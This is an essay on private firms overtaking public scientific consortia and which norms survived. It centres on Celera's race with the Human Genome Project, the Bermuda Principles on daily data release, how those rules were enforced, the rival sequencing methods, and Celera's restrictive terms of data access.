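# When private firms overtook public scientific consortia, and which norms survived

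## What counts as a race, and what counts as a norm that survived

A public consortium is a group of institutions that governments or research charities fund to pursue one large scientific or technical goal together. Its members follow a shared plan and shared rules, such as rules about publishing data or protecting the people involved. The term also covers a single agency working with its partners. A private entrant is a firm that pursues the same goal, intending to reach it sooner, more cheaply or on different terms. Private entrants have matched or passed public efforts in genomics, human spaceflight, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and language models.

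The best-known case is the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA, funded mostly by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would finish the job in three years, ahead of the public target of 2005. The public laboratories were working under the Bermuda Principles, a 1996 agreement to release human DNA sequence freely and within about a day of producing it. Celera had made no such commitment and meant to sell access to its data. Smaglik, in *Privatizing the Human Genome?*, listed ownership of the data among the questions that scientists and officials had to settle before the two efforts could have a formal relationship.

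At that point, the public side might drop its rules to keep pace. The firm might instead adopt them, from conviction or because a customer or legislature insists. Or the two might continue under different rules, in which case a lot depends on whose product people use.

### Why governments build consortia, and why firms enter anyway

The standard argument for public money is that no firm will pay for research with high social value but low private returns. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg and the economist Richard Nelson accept this argument but consider it incomplete. In *Public vs. Proprietary Science* (2002), they argue that public funding can make sense even where firms would do the work, because a firm that pays for knowledge will usually restrict its use. A patent holder charges more than it costs to serve one extra user, which shuts out people who could have covered that cost. A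 researcher who needs someone else's patented material or private database has to find the owner, negotiate terms and wait for approval before starting work. The owner of a fundamental discovery can also block rivals from a whole line of research. These problems are worst for shared infrastructure, such as a reference sequence or an archive, because thousands of other people will want to build on it.

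A consortium can also organise work on a scale that ordinary research grants do not. The Human Genome Project brought together more than 2,000 researchers who answered to different funders. Green, Watson and Collins (2015), in *Twenty-five years of big biology*, credit its success partly to those researchers' willingness to give up individual recognition for the collective result. (All three directed the NIH's genome institute, so they are not neutral.)

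Firms do sometimes give such goods away. In 1993 the drug company Merck began a partnership with Washington University in St. Louis to sequence fragments of human genes and release them to everyone, usually within 48 hours. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) attributes this to a spirit of open science, a wish to thwart patents by smaller companies that were selling gene data, and the need for the nonprofit unit of Merck that funded the work to show that its parent got no privileged access. Merck sold drugs, not data, so it lost little by releasing the sequences and avoided having to pay others for them. Celera was in the opposite position, because the consortium was giving away what it hoped to sell.

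Timing partly explains why a firm would enter a field on those terms. Private money in the life sciences has followed government money with a lag of several years, according to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003), so an entrant can usually draw on methods and trained people that the public has already paid for. It can often draw on public data too, as Celera could with the public sequence database, which was free to everyone.

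New equipment can also make it possible for a private firm to enter. In January 1998 the manufacturer Applied Biosystems finished work on a much faster sequencing machine. It could sell the machines to the public laboratories, but it stood to make more money by controlling genome data and selling that, as Lambright (2002) recounts in *Managing "Big Science"*, a management history of the genome project. Applied Biosystems approached Venter, and its parent company supplied the capital.

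Firms can also make decisions without the committees that public projects rely on. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), who ran the genome project for its three main funders, explain in *The Human Genome Project* that its leaders deliberately made decisions from the bottom up, through peer review, advisory councils and workshops that gathered the opinions of hundreds of scientists. Eisenberg and Nelson think peer review does much to keep public science independent and of high quality but may favour conventional approaches over bold ones. Twice in the 1990s, private investors backed a sequencing strategy of Venter's that academic scientists had doubted or passed over.

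Firms could also expect revenue from private gene databases, since drug companies had been signing access agreements at prices from under $10 million to over $100 million. Eisenberg and Nelson still found Celera's business plan surprising, because earlier firms had already found and tried to patent many of the commercially promising genes. Investors nevertheless valued Celera at more than $2 billion by the end of 1999, so a firm can start a race without a sound business case if investors believe it has one.

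### Norms and the instruments that carry them

*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) uses the definition of a norm that is now standard among political scientists: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." Identity matters because people follow even norms they dislike in order to keep their standing in the group that holds them. A private entrant causes trouble because a firm that answers to shareholders and customers has less of that standing to lose.

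Finnemore also separates norms from principles, which state a goal and may not specify who has to do what. Her example of a principle that is not a norm is the claim that information ought to be free. By the same test, "the genome belongs to everyone" is a principle, while "each laboratory in the project deposits its new sequence within a day" is a norm, which a laboratory can clearly break.

Two kinds of norm matter in these races. Data-sharing norms settle what participants release, to whom and when. The most demanding is pre-publication release, which means making data public as they are produced, before any paper appears. Safety norms protect people whom the work could hurt, such as astronauts, patients and research subjects. A data-sharing norm may threaten a firm's revenue directly, but a breach is easy to spot because anyone can look in the database. A safety lapse can stay hidden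 until somebody is hurt, and the harm can't be undone, whereas withheld data can still be released later. But a firm has selfish reasons to avoid a fatal accident and few to contribute to a competitor's database. The two kinds of norm can also conflict. Genetic data come from people with a claim to privacy, and many genomics policies now accept controls on access for that reason, according to *The international data governance landscape*.

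Four instruments can carry a norm of either family, and they differ mainly in whom they reach.

Custom and peer pressure influence the members of a community. In the 1970s and 1980s, biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans* shared maps, techniques and worm strains long before publication, partly through a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the genome project's daily release of data to this community. Even there, some members dissented, notably young researchers who needed publications to get a permanent job.

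Grant conditions apply to anyone who takes the money. Since 2014 the NIH has required researchers to share almost all the large-scale genomic data they generate or analyse with its funds, but a firm funded by private investors can ignore the condition.

A government can set requirements for firms that want its business through purchase contracts. NASA, for example, will not routinely fly its astronauts on a company's spacecraft until the agency has certified the craft as acceptably safe for them, a process called human rating. Sellers can also set terms in contracts. In the 1990s, the owners of private gene databases asked universities to agree in advance to share future intellectual property, and the universities balked.

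Statutes apply to everyone in the jurisdiction, including firms with no grant or government contract. A statute can also delay a norm. The US "learning period", for example, is a moratorium on most federal rules protecting people aboard commercial spacecraft, and it runs until January 1, 2028. One instrument can also limit another. The Bayh-Dole Act, a US law on publicly funded inventions, generally lets grant recipients keep title to what they invent. So when the NIH wanted data on common DNA differences between people to stay public, it told applicants that it would weigh their sharing plans in funding decisions and monitor their patenting, rather than banning patents outright. Eisenberg and Nelson thought even this was arguably in tension with the spirit of the Act.

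Finnemore warns that law is not always the strongest form of a norm. Laws against file sharing never had much support from the people who shared files, and governments sign human rights treaties that they then refuse to implement.

### Three meanings of "overtook"

A firm can overtake a public project by finishing first, performing better, or becoming the supplier the public side depends on. It may do one of these without the others.

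Who won a race depends on which milestone counts as the finish. In June 2000 the White House officially declared the genome race a tie at a ceremony, although neither side had a complete sequence. The public project had by then added an interim goal, a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome, which served as a symbolic finish line. It completed the finished version in 2003. A firm that beats a consortium to a draft has not necessarily beaten it to the consortium's original goal.

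Better performance means doing comparable work faster, more cheaply or more accurately, regardless of who finishes first. Celera's best evidence of better performance was sequencing the fruit fly genome in four months. Lambright puts that at a tenth of the time taken for the previous largest genome, which came from a much less complex organism. Such comparisons somewhat favor the later entrant, which has better machines and access to the public side's results.

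Dependence is easier to miss, because it can grow while the public project is still winning. Applied Biosystems sold the same new machines to Celera and to the public laboratories. "We set off an arms race and we were in the arms business," said Tony White, who ran the parent company. The National Cancer Institute, itself part of the NIH, became a paying subscriber to Celera's database. Of the three meanings, dependence probably matters most for norms. An agency that buys from a firm can write conditions into the contract, but it has little leverage if it has nowhere else to buy.

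### When a norm has survived

Scholars of international relations often reach competing conclusions about how robust a norm is. Some look at its legal standing, some at whether people comply and some at how far the parties agree on it, as *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) sets out. For a race between a public project and a firm, three questions cover most of this ground:

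- Did the public side keep the norm while it was under pressure?
- Did the firm adopt it?
- Did it last after the race was over?

A norm can count as kept without perfect compliance, because almost no norm is followed perfectly. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some heads of public sequencing centres never tried to release their data daily, and the rule was partly an aspiration. The daily-release rule still counts as kept because the project's funders continued to treat it as the standard and made China's entry in 1999 conditional on accepting it.

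Firms often adopt a norm only partially. Some AI developers publish a model's code and weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) but withhold the training data or the tools they used to evaluate it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "open-washing". That seems harsh as a general verdict, since outsiders can still run and modify the model, though they cannot check how the developer made it. A promise to follow a norm is even weaker evidence of its survival than partial adoption. Celera said at the start that it would release raw data every quarter, but it never did.

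The hardest test of a norm is whether it lasts after the race, and one norm from a project can pass while another fails. Geneticists, including many in private companies, now release data by default. The Human Genome Project also spent about 5 percent of its NIH budget on research into the ethical, legal and social consequences of its work, such as threats to privacy and genetic discrimination. Green and colleagues report with regret that most later consortia have no dedicated programme of that kind.

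### What a handful of cases can support

A list of famous races probably overstates how often firms catch up. The cases are few, and people know about them because a visible contest took place, while failed entrants are less well documented. Early in the genome project, for example, the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert tried and failed to raise venture capital for a private genomics company, so there was no race to study.

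The cases are also not independent. The NIH's genome institute alone has helped launch more than 25 consortium projects since 2000, and the genome project's data rules served as a model for much of what followed. The survival of a similar norm in several cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were independent.

Participants also wrote much of the history. Venter remembered offering to cooperate when he first met the NIH's leaders in 1998, while Francis Collins, who led the public project, remembered Venter offering to cooperate only on his own terms.

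The biggest gap is that nobody can observe the same project without the firm. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the genome appeared sooner and with more data than either side would have managed alone. Eisenberg and Nelson say much the same. This is plausible, but some directors of the public sequencing centres had been calling for a dramatic speed-up since the mid-1990s, and Collins was discussing closer coordination with them in December 1997, months before Celera existed. Some of the speed that people credit to the race might have come anyway.

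The effect on norms is even harder to isolate, because a rival can strengthen a rule that it chooses not to follow. When Celera's arrival put the public project's survival in doubt, the project's defenders could point out that scientists around the world were already using its freely released data. Daily release became one of the arguments for continuing to fund the project.

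## Celera against the Human Genome Project, 1998 to 2001

### A working habit of the worm laboratories

The Bermuda Principles grew out of two laboratories' habit of sharing unfinished data on the nematode worm *C. elegans*. In 1983 John Sulston, a biologist in Cambridge, England, began building a physical map of the worm's genome, a set of overlapping DNA fragments in their order along the chromosomes. Other worm biologists knew roughly where particular genes lay. Sulston needed their results to tie his fragments to genes, and they needed his fragments to find the genes, so he sent out the map while it was still incomplete. The computer network was too slow to carry it, so he often sent copies on magnetic tape. Robert Waterston's group at Washington University in St. Louis joined the work, and around 1990 the two laboratories moved on from mapping to sequencing.

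Maxson Jones and colleagues, working partly from Waterston's records, found that Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories released only finished sequence until 1993, so that other researchers would not build on faulty data. A sequencing machine reads only a few hundred bases (the chemical letters of DNA) at a time. A computer joins overlapping reads into longer stretches, called assemblies, and people then finish the sequence by closing gaps and correcting errors. Even with this extra work, the laboratories almost always released their sequence well inside the six months that the NIH and the Department of Energy had allowed since 1992. The computational biologist Phil Green and his colleagues then wrote programs that scored the reliability of each base and joined reads more accurately. Sulston and Waterston came to trust their unfinished assemblies, and in late 1994 they began posting those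 too, aiming to do so every day.

Daily release let each laboratory see what the other had covered, and a biologist hunting for a gene did not have to wait for a paper. There was no market in worm genes, so the two laboratories gave up little by releasing their data. Human genes did have commercial value, as the patent fight over the breast cancer genes was showing at the time.

### Bermuda, February 1996

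In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, which the laboratories had barely begun. Sulston and Waterston proposed that everybody adopt their practice, and in the final session Sulston drafted terms on a whiteboard. Large centres would automatically release assemblies of more than 1,000 bases, "preferably daily", and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. All the data would be free and in the public domain. The threshold came from the worm project, where 1,000 bases was the shortest assembly the two men thought likely to be accurate.

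Several delegates disliked the idea. One asked what harm another week would do, since there was already enough sloppy sequence in circulation. Another said that many people in the room were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks.

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington and one of the founders of genome mapping, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open access and did not want to patent sequences, but he objected that a laboratory head needs more than 24 hours to find out whether the machine was running properly and the technician was competent. He told Waterston afterwards that the meeting had turned a technical question into a moral one. Venter, who then ran a nonprofit sequencing institute, made a related argument in *Science* with his colleague Mark Adams. They did not mind some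 centres choosing to release data nightly, but they objected to imposing this on every laboratory, because it meant publishing results that neither peer reviewers nor the laboratory itself had properly checked.

These objections were reasonable. The yeast project managed without daily release, and the laboratories mapping the human and mouse genomes had just moved from a 90-day to a 30-day schedule. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was only sometimes, if ever, necessary for its supporters' stated goals. The better argument for daily release was about trust. A handful of large centres were about to receive most of the money, and any delay would let them see the genome before everyone else. Sulston and his colleague David Bentley wrote that instant release would "avoid any suspicion of large centres exploiting the sequence unfairly". Publication also blocked patents on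 genes whose function nobody yet knew, because it made the sequence prior art, meaning existing public knowledge that defeats a later claim to have invented it.

The delegates voted by a show of hands, each in a personal capacity. Official accounts called the result unanimous. In his notes, Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place and "I think we agreed" in another. Olson, who was not there, doubted that even a majority supported the Principles.

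### Enforcement without a law

No statute backed the Principles, and most of the people at the meeting had no authority to bind their governments. The Principles' influence came from the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. The Trust made the Principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. On April 9 of that year the NIH attached a softer version to its own pilot grants, asking for release "as rapidly as possible" and calling raw sequence inappropriate for patents. The Bayh-Dole Act prevented the NIH from forbidding patents, so it told grantees that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence. Grantees seem to have made no such attempts.

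The annual strategy meetings provided a different kind of sanction. Centres announced in advance which stretches of the genome they meant to sequence, and from 1997 no centre could claim more than about three times the amount it had released in the preceding year. A centre that withheld its data therefore lost its claim to new stretches in front of its peers. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

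Germany was the hardest test of daily release. Its research ministry had brought eight drug and chemical companies into an association that paid for a patenting and licensing agency. In return, the companies got access to data from the German genome programme three months before the public. The ministry also had a legal reason to worry about daily release. American law let inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but many other countries gave no such grace period, so immediate publication could rule out patents there even on genes whose function a laboratory had worked out.

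On March 21, 1997, Collins and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, wrote to the ministry that Germany would by definition not be taking part in the Human Genome Project if the restrictions continued. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing groups, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could publish his data immediately. The ministry had begun an informal moratorium on privileged access that month, and by the 1998 meeting it had formally exempted the sequencing groups. It kept the old policy for other German genome laboratories until 2004, and later could not trace any patents to that policy.

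Germany risked losing its place in the project, and that threat was enough, though it was narrower than the press suggested. *Nature* reported that foreign geneticists might block German colleagues' access to vital material, but nobody could cut them off from data that were free to the whole world. Collins, Patrinos and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust sent a milder letter to Japan in March 1998. The Japanese agency never adopted a new written policy but let its scientists ignore the old one. The French national sequencing centre also followed the rule for its own projects without a formal policy.

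Practice lagged behind the rule, even among its champions. A month before the first Bermuda meeting, Sulston's own laboratory, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, was posting its unfinished data weekly, while St. Louis posted nightly. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months, and technical difficulties continued in 1998. Venter's promise of quarterly release that spring therefore roughly matched what some members of the public project had done the year before, though they were obliged to release data faster.

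### Two ways to sequence a genome

The public project sequenced one mapped piece at a time. Sulston (2002), in *The Common Thread*, his memoir of the project, describes the method roughly as follows:

1. Break many copies of the genome into fragments about 150,000 bases long, and put each into a bacterium, which copies the fragment as it multiplies. The copied fragments are known as clones.
2. Work out where each clone belongs, using marker sequences whose positions are already known and comparing the clones' "fingerprints" to find overlaps.
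3. Choose a set of clones that overlap only slightly and together span the chromosome.
4. Break each chosen clone at random into pieces of about 2,000 bases, sequence them, and let a computer join the reads by their overlaps.
5. Finish the result by closing gaps and correcting errors until there is no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

The whole-genome shotgun skips the second and third steps. The laboratory breaks the entire genome into random fragments, sequences them and assembles everything at once by computer. Celera read both ends of each fragment and used fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases, which gave the program the approximate distance between the two reads in each pair. When a pair straddled a gap, the program could put the assembled sequences on either side in the right order, forming a scaffold.

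Both methods read each stretch of DNA several times, because random reads leave gaps. If every base is read *c* times on average, the chance of missing a particular base is about *e*^−*c*. Twofold coverage misses about 13.5 percent of the bases, fivefold coverage about 0.7 percent and tenfold coverage less than 0.01 percent. Real results are worse, since some stretches of DNA do not grow well in bacteria.

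The serious difficulty with the shotgun method was repetition. About half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, against about 2 percent in a typical bacterium. A read from a repeat may seem to overlap with reads from many parts of the genome. In the mapped method, the computer only has to sort out the repeats within one clone, whose position is already known, whereas in a whole-genome assembly a wrong match can join pieces of different chromosomes.

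Venter's institute had shown in 1995 that whole-genome shotgun sequencing worked on a bacterium with a genome of about two million bases. At the 1996 Bermuda meeting, the geneticist James Weber proposed using it on the human genome, which is more than a thousand times larger. He and the computer scientist Gene Myers then wrote a paper arguing for it. Green published a detailed rebuttal, and the project's leaders turned the idea down. Myers later joined Celera and worked on its genome assembly.

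### The announcement and the hearing

Venter and Michael Hunkapiller, the head of Applied Biosystems, told Collins and the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, about their plan on May 8, 1998, in an airport lounge outside Washington. Perkin-Elmer, the parent company of Applied Biosystems, would put up $300 million or more. The firm would run 230 of the new sequencing machines, produce 100 million bases of raw sequence a day, and have a "substantially complete" genome in 2001. Venter put the cost at about a tenth of the public project's $3 billion. He also suggested that the public laboratories leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse.

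Sulston thought the comparison unfair, and he was right about the figures. The $3 billion also paid for the worm, fly and yeast genomes, new technology and research on ethics. The public target of 2005 was for finished sequence, whereas Venter planned to stop at what an automated process could produce. But Sulston concedes that Venter had a proven record of running large sequencing laboratories, and that the company could equal or exceed the world's output of raw sequence if the untested machines worked.

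Celera's business plan puzzled the public side more than its science did. Venter said Celera would release its data every three months and seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. Sulston could not see how a firm would make money selling information it also gave away, and he expected Venter to back away from the promise when shareholders objected.

The Wellcome Trust acted first, on May 13, when its governors doubled the Sanger Centre's funding for human sequencing. This let the centre take on a third of the genome instead of a sixth. Two days later Morgan announced the increase to genome scientists at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, who gave him a standing ovation. He added that the Trust was prepared to challenge patents on basic genomic information in court. The source of the money mattered as well as the amount, because Congress could close down the American part of the project but had no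 say over a British charity.

In June a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science held a hearing on whether the new company made the federal programme redundant. Olson was one of the public project's strongest witnesses. "What we have is a press release," he said of Venter's plan, and he predicted that a shotgun assembly would have 100,000 serious gaps. Venter praised the public project but said it should be judged by whether it could adapt to new initiatives. He said that public availability was essential to his business plan and that his company's actions would make the human genome "unpatentable", apart from 100 to 300 genes that it would study in full.

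Collins contrasted Celera's plan for quarterly release with the 24-hour standard of the Bermuda Principles. "Any delay can result in wasted effort in research," he told the members. The economist Heidi Williams later measured the harm done by restricted access. Collins also pointed out that nothing bound Celera to its promise, and that its managers or stockholders might change their minds. This second argument was stronger because it applied however quickly Celera released its data, and Celera's later conduct supported it. The subcommittee heard nothing that persuaded it to end support for the public project. Vernon Ehlers, a congressman with a doctorate in physics, wanted to see how both efforts progressed, provided that the public project's higher-quality sequence was guaranteed.

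It is hard to say how much of this the data rule achieved, since Olson's warnings about gaps favoured the same result. Collins also overstated the contrast when he told the committee that, to his knowledge, none of the genome centres was seeking intellectual property. That was fair for raw sequence, but laboratories in the project did patent genes whose function they had worked out, much as Venter said he would. Waterston has said he is not sure the Bermuda agreement would have had the same impact without Celera.

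### What the public project changed and what it kept

In September 1998 Collins announced a new plan to produce a "working draft" of more than 90 percent of the genome by 2001 and the finished sequence by 2003, two years ahead of the original target. In February 1999 the heads of the largest centres brought the draft forward again, to the spring of 2000.

Waterston and Sulston had proposed something similar in 1994, a fast draft to speed up the project, but their bid failed. Olson was among the doubters then, fearing that nobody would come back to finish the job. So the public side had the idea of a draft before Celera existed, but it had not agreed to fund one. Venter's announcement led to that agreement within a year.

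The faster schedule made the project somewhat less international. In March 1999 the NIH gave $81.6 million to three centres: Washington University, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts and Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. With the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's institute, they became known as the G5. The other countries' groups learned of the new deadline when it was announced, and could keep their assigned regions only if they kept pace. Rosenthal, who had fought his own government over data release, told *Science* that the announcement gave the impression that his group was not needed.

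The project also bought the same machines as Celera, at about $300,000 each. The Whitehead ordered 125. The Sanger Centre ordered 30 at first and kept its older machines running, a choice that Sulston thinks slowed it down.

The Human Genome Project kept its method of sequencing mapped clones, but only after a bad-tempered argument. In the autumn of 1998 Eric Lander, who ran the Whitehead's centre, wanted laboratories to sequence randomly picked clones and map them afterwards, because mapped clones were in short supply. Sulston feared that some groups would pick out clones containing valuable genes and that nobody would be responsible for finishing the sequence. He sent Collins an email headed "Friendly fire", accusing him of being about to destroy the international project, which Venter had failed to do. The centres agreed on a compromise in which Waterston's laboratory supplied most of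 the mapped clones.

The Department of Energy also came close to breaking the data rule that autumn. Without telling Collins, Patrinos had drafted an agreement under which the department would supply Celera with clones, and the two would work together on three human chromosomes and look for genes that might make drug targets. The terms broke the Bermuda Principles. At a meeting in December the heads of the other big centres, Lander most vehemently, pressed the department's group until it withdrew. Lander's role is significant because he was also the scientist most worried about losing to Celera.

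A year later, supporters of the rule challenged it. Sulston recalls that his colleague Tim Hubbard wanted to protect the public data with a licence modelled on free software, which would let anybody use and redistribute the sequence but not add new restrictions. This would have stopped Celera from including the public data in a product that its customers could not pass on. The Wellcome Trust's lawyer drafted the terms. The staff of the public databases objected that they had always provided data without conditions, and that other firms had sold products containing public data for years. The G5 dropped the plan, and Celera continued to use the public project's data, all of which remained available to it.

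The Bermuda rule required daily release of assemblies, but not of the raw traces that other people could use to check them. When Celera asked Sulston and Waterston for the worm genome's raw traces to test its assembly program, they hesitated, partly because extracting the files would take someone's time, and offered to trade the files for a copy of the program. Venter had a fair point when he argued that the data should be available to anyone because the work was publicly funded.

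Celera did accept public release in one case. To prove its method, it sequenced the fruit fly with Gerald Rubin, a geneticist whose publicly funded group at Berkeley had already begun the job. Rubin agreed on condition that all the data go into the public database, and both sides signed a memorandum to that effect. When a notice appeared on the database's website forbidding redistribution of the fly data, Rubin intervened and the notice was removed in less than two days. Celera needed the fly biologists Rubin could bring in to help interpret the sequence, and the fly genome was worth far less commercially than the human one.

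### The brokered tie

In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 81 percent of the human genome and, with public data added, had 90 percent. Celera had read the genome about 1.75 times over, and the formula above predicts that random reads at that depth will touch about 83 percent of the bases, though too thinly to assemble into much. The public project had about half of the genome in draft, at greater depth, and so could be expected to supply about half of what Celera had missed. Many reporters wrongly took the announcement to mean that Celera had done nine times as much as the public project. Celera also said that it would stop at fourfold coverage instead of the planned tenfold, which meant relying on the public sequence for the rest.

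Meanwhile the two sides had tried to merge their data. They met on December 29, 1999. Tony White, the head of Celera's parent company, wanted to bar other firms from commercial use of the combined sequence for three to five years, and Collins would accept a year at most. After two months of unanswered calls, the public negotiators sent Venter a confidential letter setting out their differences, and in March the Wellcome Trust released it to the press. White and Venter denounced the leak, which made the genome project look underhand.

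On March 14, 2000, President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for free access to the raw human sequence. An early White House briefing gave reporters the mistaken impression that their statement threatened patents on genes with a proven use. Ten biotechnology companies together lost $30 billion in market value in a day. Clinton, tired of the quarrel, told his science adviser to "make these guys work together". Patrinos invited Venter and Collins to his house for beer and pizza, and over several such evenings they agreed to make a joint announcement, publish simultaneously and stop criticizing each other in public.

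They chose June 26 because both leaders were free that day. At the Cold Spring Harbor meeting in May, the public project had announced that 85 percent of the genome was in draft (Strivens 2000, *Life Will Never Be the Same*). Sulston later wrote, "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" He was not sure that the project had reached its 90 percent target by the day of the ceremony, and he believed that Celera's data were thin as well.

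The papers followed in February 2001, a day apart. The public paper, in *Nature*, described a draft by 20 groups that covered 94 percent of the genome, according to Weitzman's *The Human Genome Consortium paper*. Celera's paper appeared in *Science*. The company ran 300 machines for nine months and generated 14.8 billion bases of sequence, roughly five times the length of the genome, according to Weitzman's *The Celera paper*. It then combined this sequence with the public data.

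### Had Celera sequenced the genome by itself?

In the opening line of its paper, which Sulston quotes, Celera credited the sequence to the whole-genome shotgun method. Waterston, Lander and Sulston disputed this in 2002 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Celera had taken public sequence, cut it by computer into short artificial reads (a step that both sides called "shredding") and fed these to its assembly program along with its own reads. According to The Scientist, the three men argued that the shredding produced a "perfect tiling path", which had few gaps and was far better than random reads of the same depth.

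At twofold coverage, real random reads miss about 13.5 percent of the bases. Celera cut its artificial reads at regular intervals, so that they covered the public sequence exactly twice and each one overlapped its neighbour by half its length. A program can rejoin such reads and recover what the public laboratories had already assembled. The three critics added that Celera had also relied on public maps to place its sequence along the chromosomes. They claimed only that this paper was not evidence that the shotgun had worked on a large genome, not that it never could.

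Myers and his colleagues at Celera replied that the critics had misdescribed the input. Celera had shredded 677,708 separate fragments from the public database, not the consortium's finished assembly. If that many fragments had covered three billion bases exactly once, they would have averaged about 4,400 bases each. Reassembling the shredded reads could restore the sequence within a fragment, but it could not show which fragment came next. The program needed Celera's own paired reads to determine that.

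The reply answers the suggestion that Celera had merely repackaged the public genome. But the 2001 sequence was still not independent, because much of its local detail came from public laboratories, and the published result did not show how well shotgun sequencing would have worked without them.

A better test came three years later. In 2001 Celera had assembled the mouse genome from its own reads alone, and the result was better than the human assemblies it had published that February. This prompted a new human assembly, which Istrail and colleagues (2004) described in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. It used only Celera's 27 million reads, which covered the genome 5.3 times, and short sequences from the ends of large clones, leaving out the shredded public data. The team compared this assembly with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003 and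 found that the two agreed on the order and orientation of 97 percent of the sequence. Most of the disagreement came from misplaced scaffolds, not from errors inside them. The team judged Celera's 2001 draft better at ordering pieces and the public draft of that year better at covering repeats.

Several of the authors, including Venter, had worked at Celera, but they used the public project's sequence as their standard, which makes the result more convincing. It shows that Green and Olson were too pessimistic about the shotgun's ability to put a human genome in order. They were right that it would struggle with repeats and leave gaps, and Sulston considered Olson's forecast of 100,000 gaps "spot-on" for the genome that Celera published. The comparison was possible only because the public laboratories had gone on to finish their sequence after the race had ended and most of the attention had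 moved elsewhere.

When Venter died in April 2026, his method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, had long been the accepted way to begin sequencing a genome. The NIH extended the Bermuda Principles to such data in 2000, and the public consortium that published a draft of the mouse genome in 2002 used the method. Laboratories now use versions of it for nearly every new species. They also use it to sequence individual people, but they usually skip the difficult step of assembly and match each read to its place on a reference genome, which descends from the one that the public project mapped, finished and made freely available.

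## Celera's terms of access and what they did to later research

### Looking, copying and buying

When the two human genome papers appeared in February 2001, the public project's sequence was already in GenBank, the NIH's public sequence database. Anyone could download it, combine it with other data and publish the result. Celera kept its sequence on its own website, and the terms of use depended on the user's employer.

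Researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions could view the assembled sequence for free after clicking to accept a licence. They could download up to a million bases a week for free, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. At that rate, downloading the 2.9 billion bases that Celera described in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001) would have taken 56 years. Researchers who agreed not to redistribute the data could get the whole sequence on a free DVD.

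Scientists at companies had to sign a material transfer agreement, the kind of contract laboratories use when they send each other cell lines. It let them check the paper's conclusions and do basic research, but any commercial use required a licence from Celera. Even viewing the sequence was risky, because a company might later struggle to prove that it had developed a product without using it. In practice, firms that wanted to use the sequence bought a subscription.

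Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Subscriptions also included software for searching and interpreting the sequence, but Celera was mostly selling earlier access. Everybody in the field knew that the public project would soon release the same genes for free. Venter said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up anyway because "they didn't want to wait for it."

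The ban on redistribution protected that business, because copyright could not. In 1991 the US Supreme Court had ruled in a telephone directory case that nobody can copyright the facts in a compilation, however much work went into gathering them. The European Union gave database makers 15 years of protection in 1996, but Congress never passed an equivalent law. Without a contract, a competitor could have copied Celera's sequence and sold it with better software. Incyte, another genomics company, was already selling a database that included public sequence.

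### Why *Science* published the paper

By 2000, leading journals would not normally print a paper reporting a DNA sequence until its authors had deposited the sequence in GenBank. *Science* instructed authors to place such data with "the appropriate data bank". Celera wanted the scientific credit that comes with a paper, so it stood to lose something if a journal refused to publish its work.

In May 2000 the outgoing editor-in-chief of *Science*, Floyd Bloom, and his successor, Donald Kennedy, wrote to both sides that access to the sequence was essential but that a ban on commercial redistribution might be acceptable. The editor who handled Celera's manuscript explains their thinking in *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study*, which partly defends the journal's position. Bloom was concerned about the lack of legal protection for databases. Kennedy had in mind a 1987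 *Science* paper on the history of sea levels, which summarised the oil company Exxon's private exploration data without releasing them. Another precedent was SWISS-PROT, a protein sequence database that had begun charging companies in 1998 because its public funding no longer covered its costs.

Celera's first proposal, in June 2000, was much stricter than the final terms. Companies would have had to pay to see any of the data, academics could only have browsed and searched it on Celera's site, and *Science* would not have kept a copy. The journal pushed for better terms through the autumn, consulting lawyers, bioethicists and NIH officials. The final terms gave companies some free access and let academics obtain the whole sequence.

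Many scientists thought this was still too little. In December 2000 Ewan Birney and Sean Eddy, two computational biologists who worked on public databases, circulated *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers*. They blamed *Science* for letting a company get credit for a publication without meeting the obligations of publishing. They did not object to Celera keeping its data secret or using the public project's data.

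Birney and Eddy's practical complaint was that computational biologists often cannot publish without redistributing sequence data. Someone studying one gene could read Celera's sequence, do an experiment and write it up, but someone comparing thousands of genes would need to copy large parts of the sequence into a new database, which Birney and Eddy could not imagine Celera allowing. They cited the biochemist Russell Doolittle, who discovered that a cancer-causing gene from a virus resembled a gene involved in normal cell growth. He could do so only because he and his son had typed published sequences into a single database by hand. If every company kept its sequences on its own website under its own contract, nobody could assemble such a collection.

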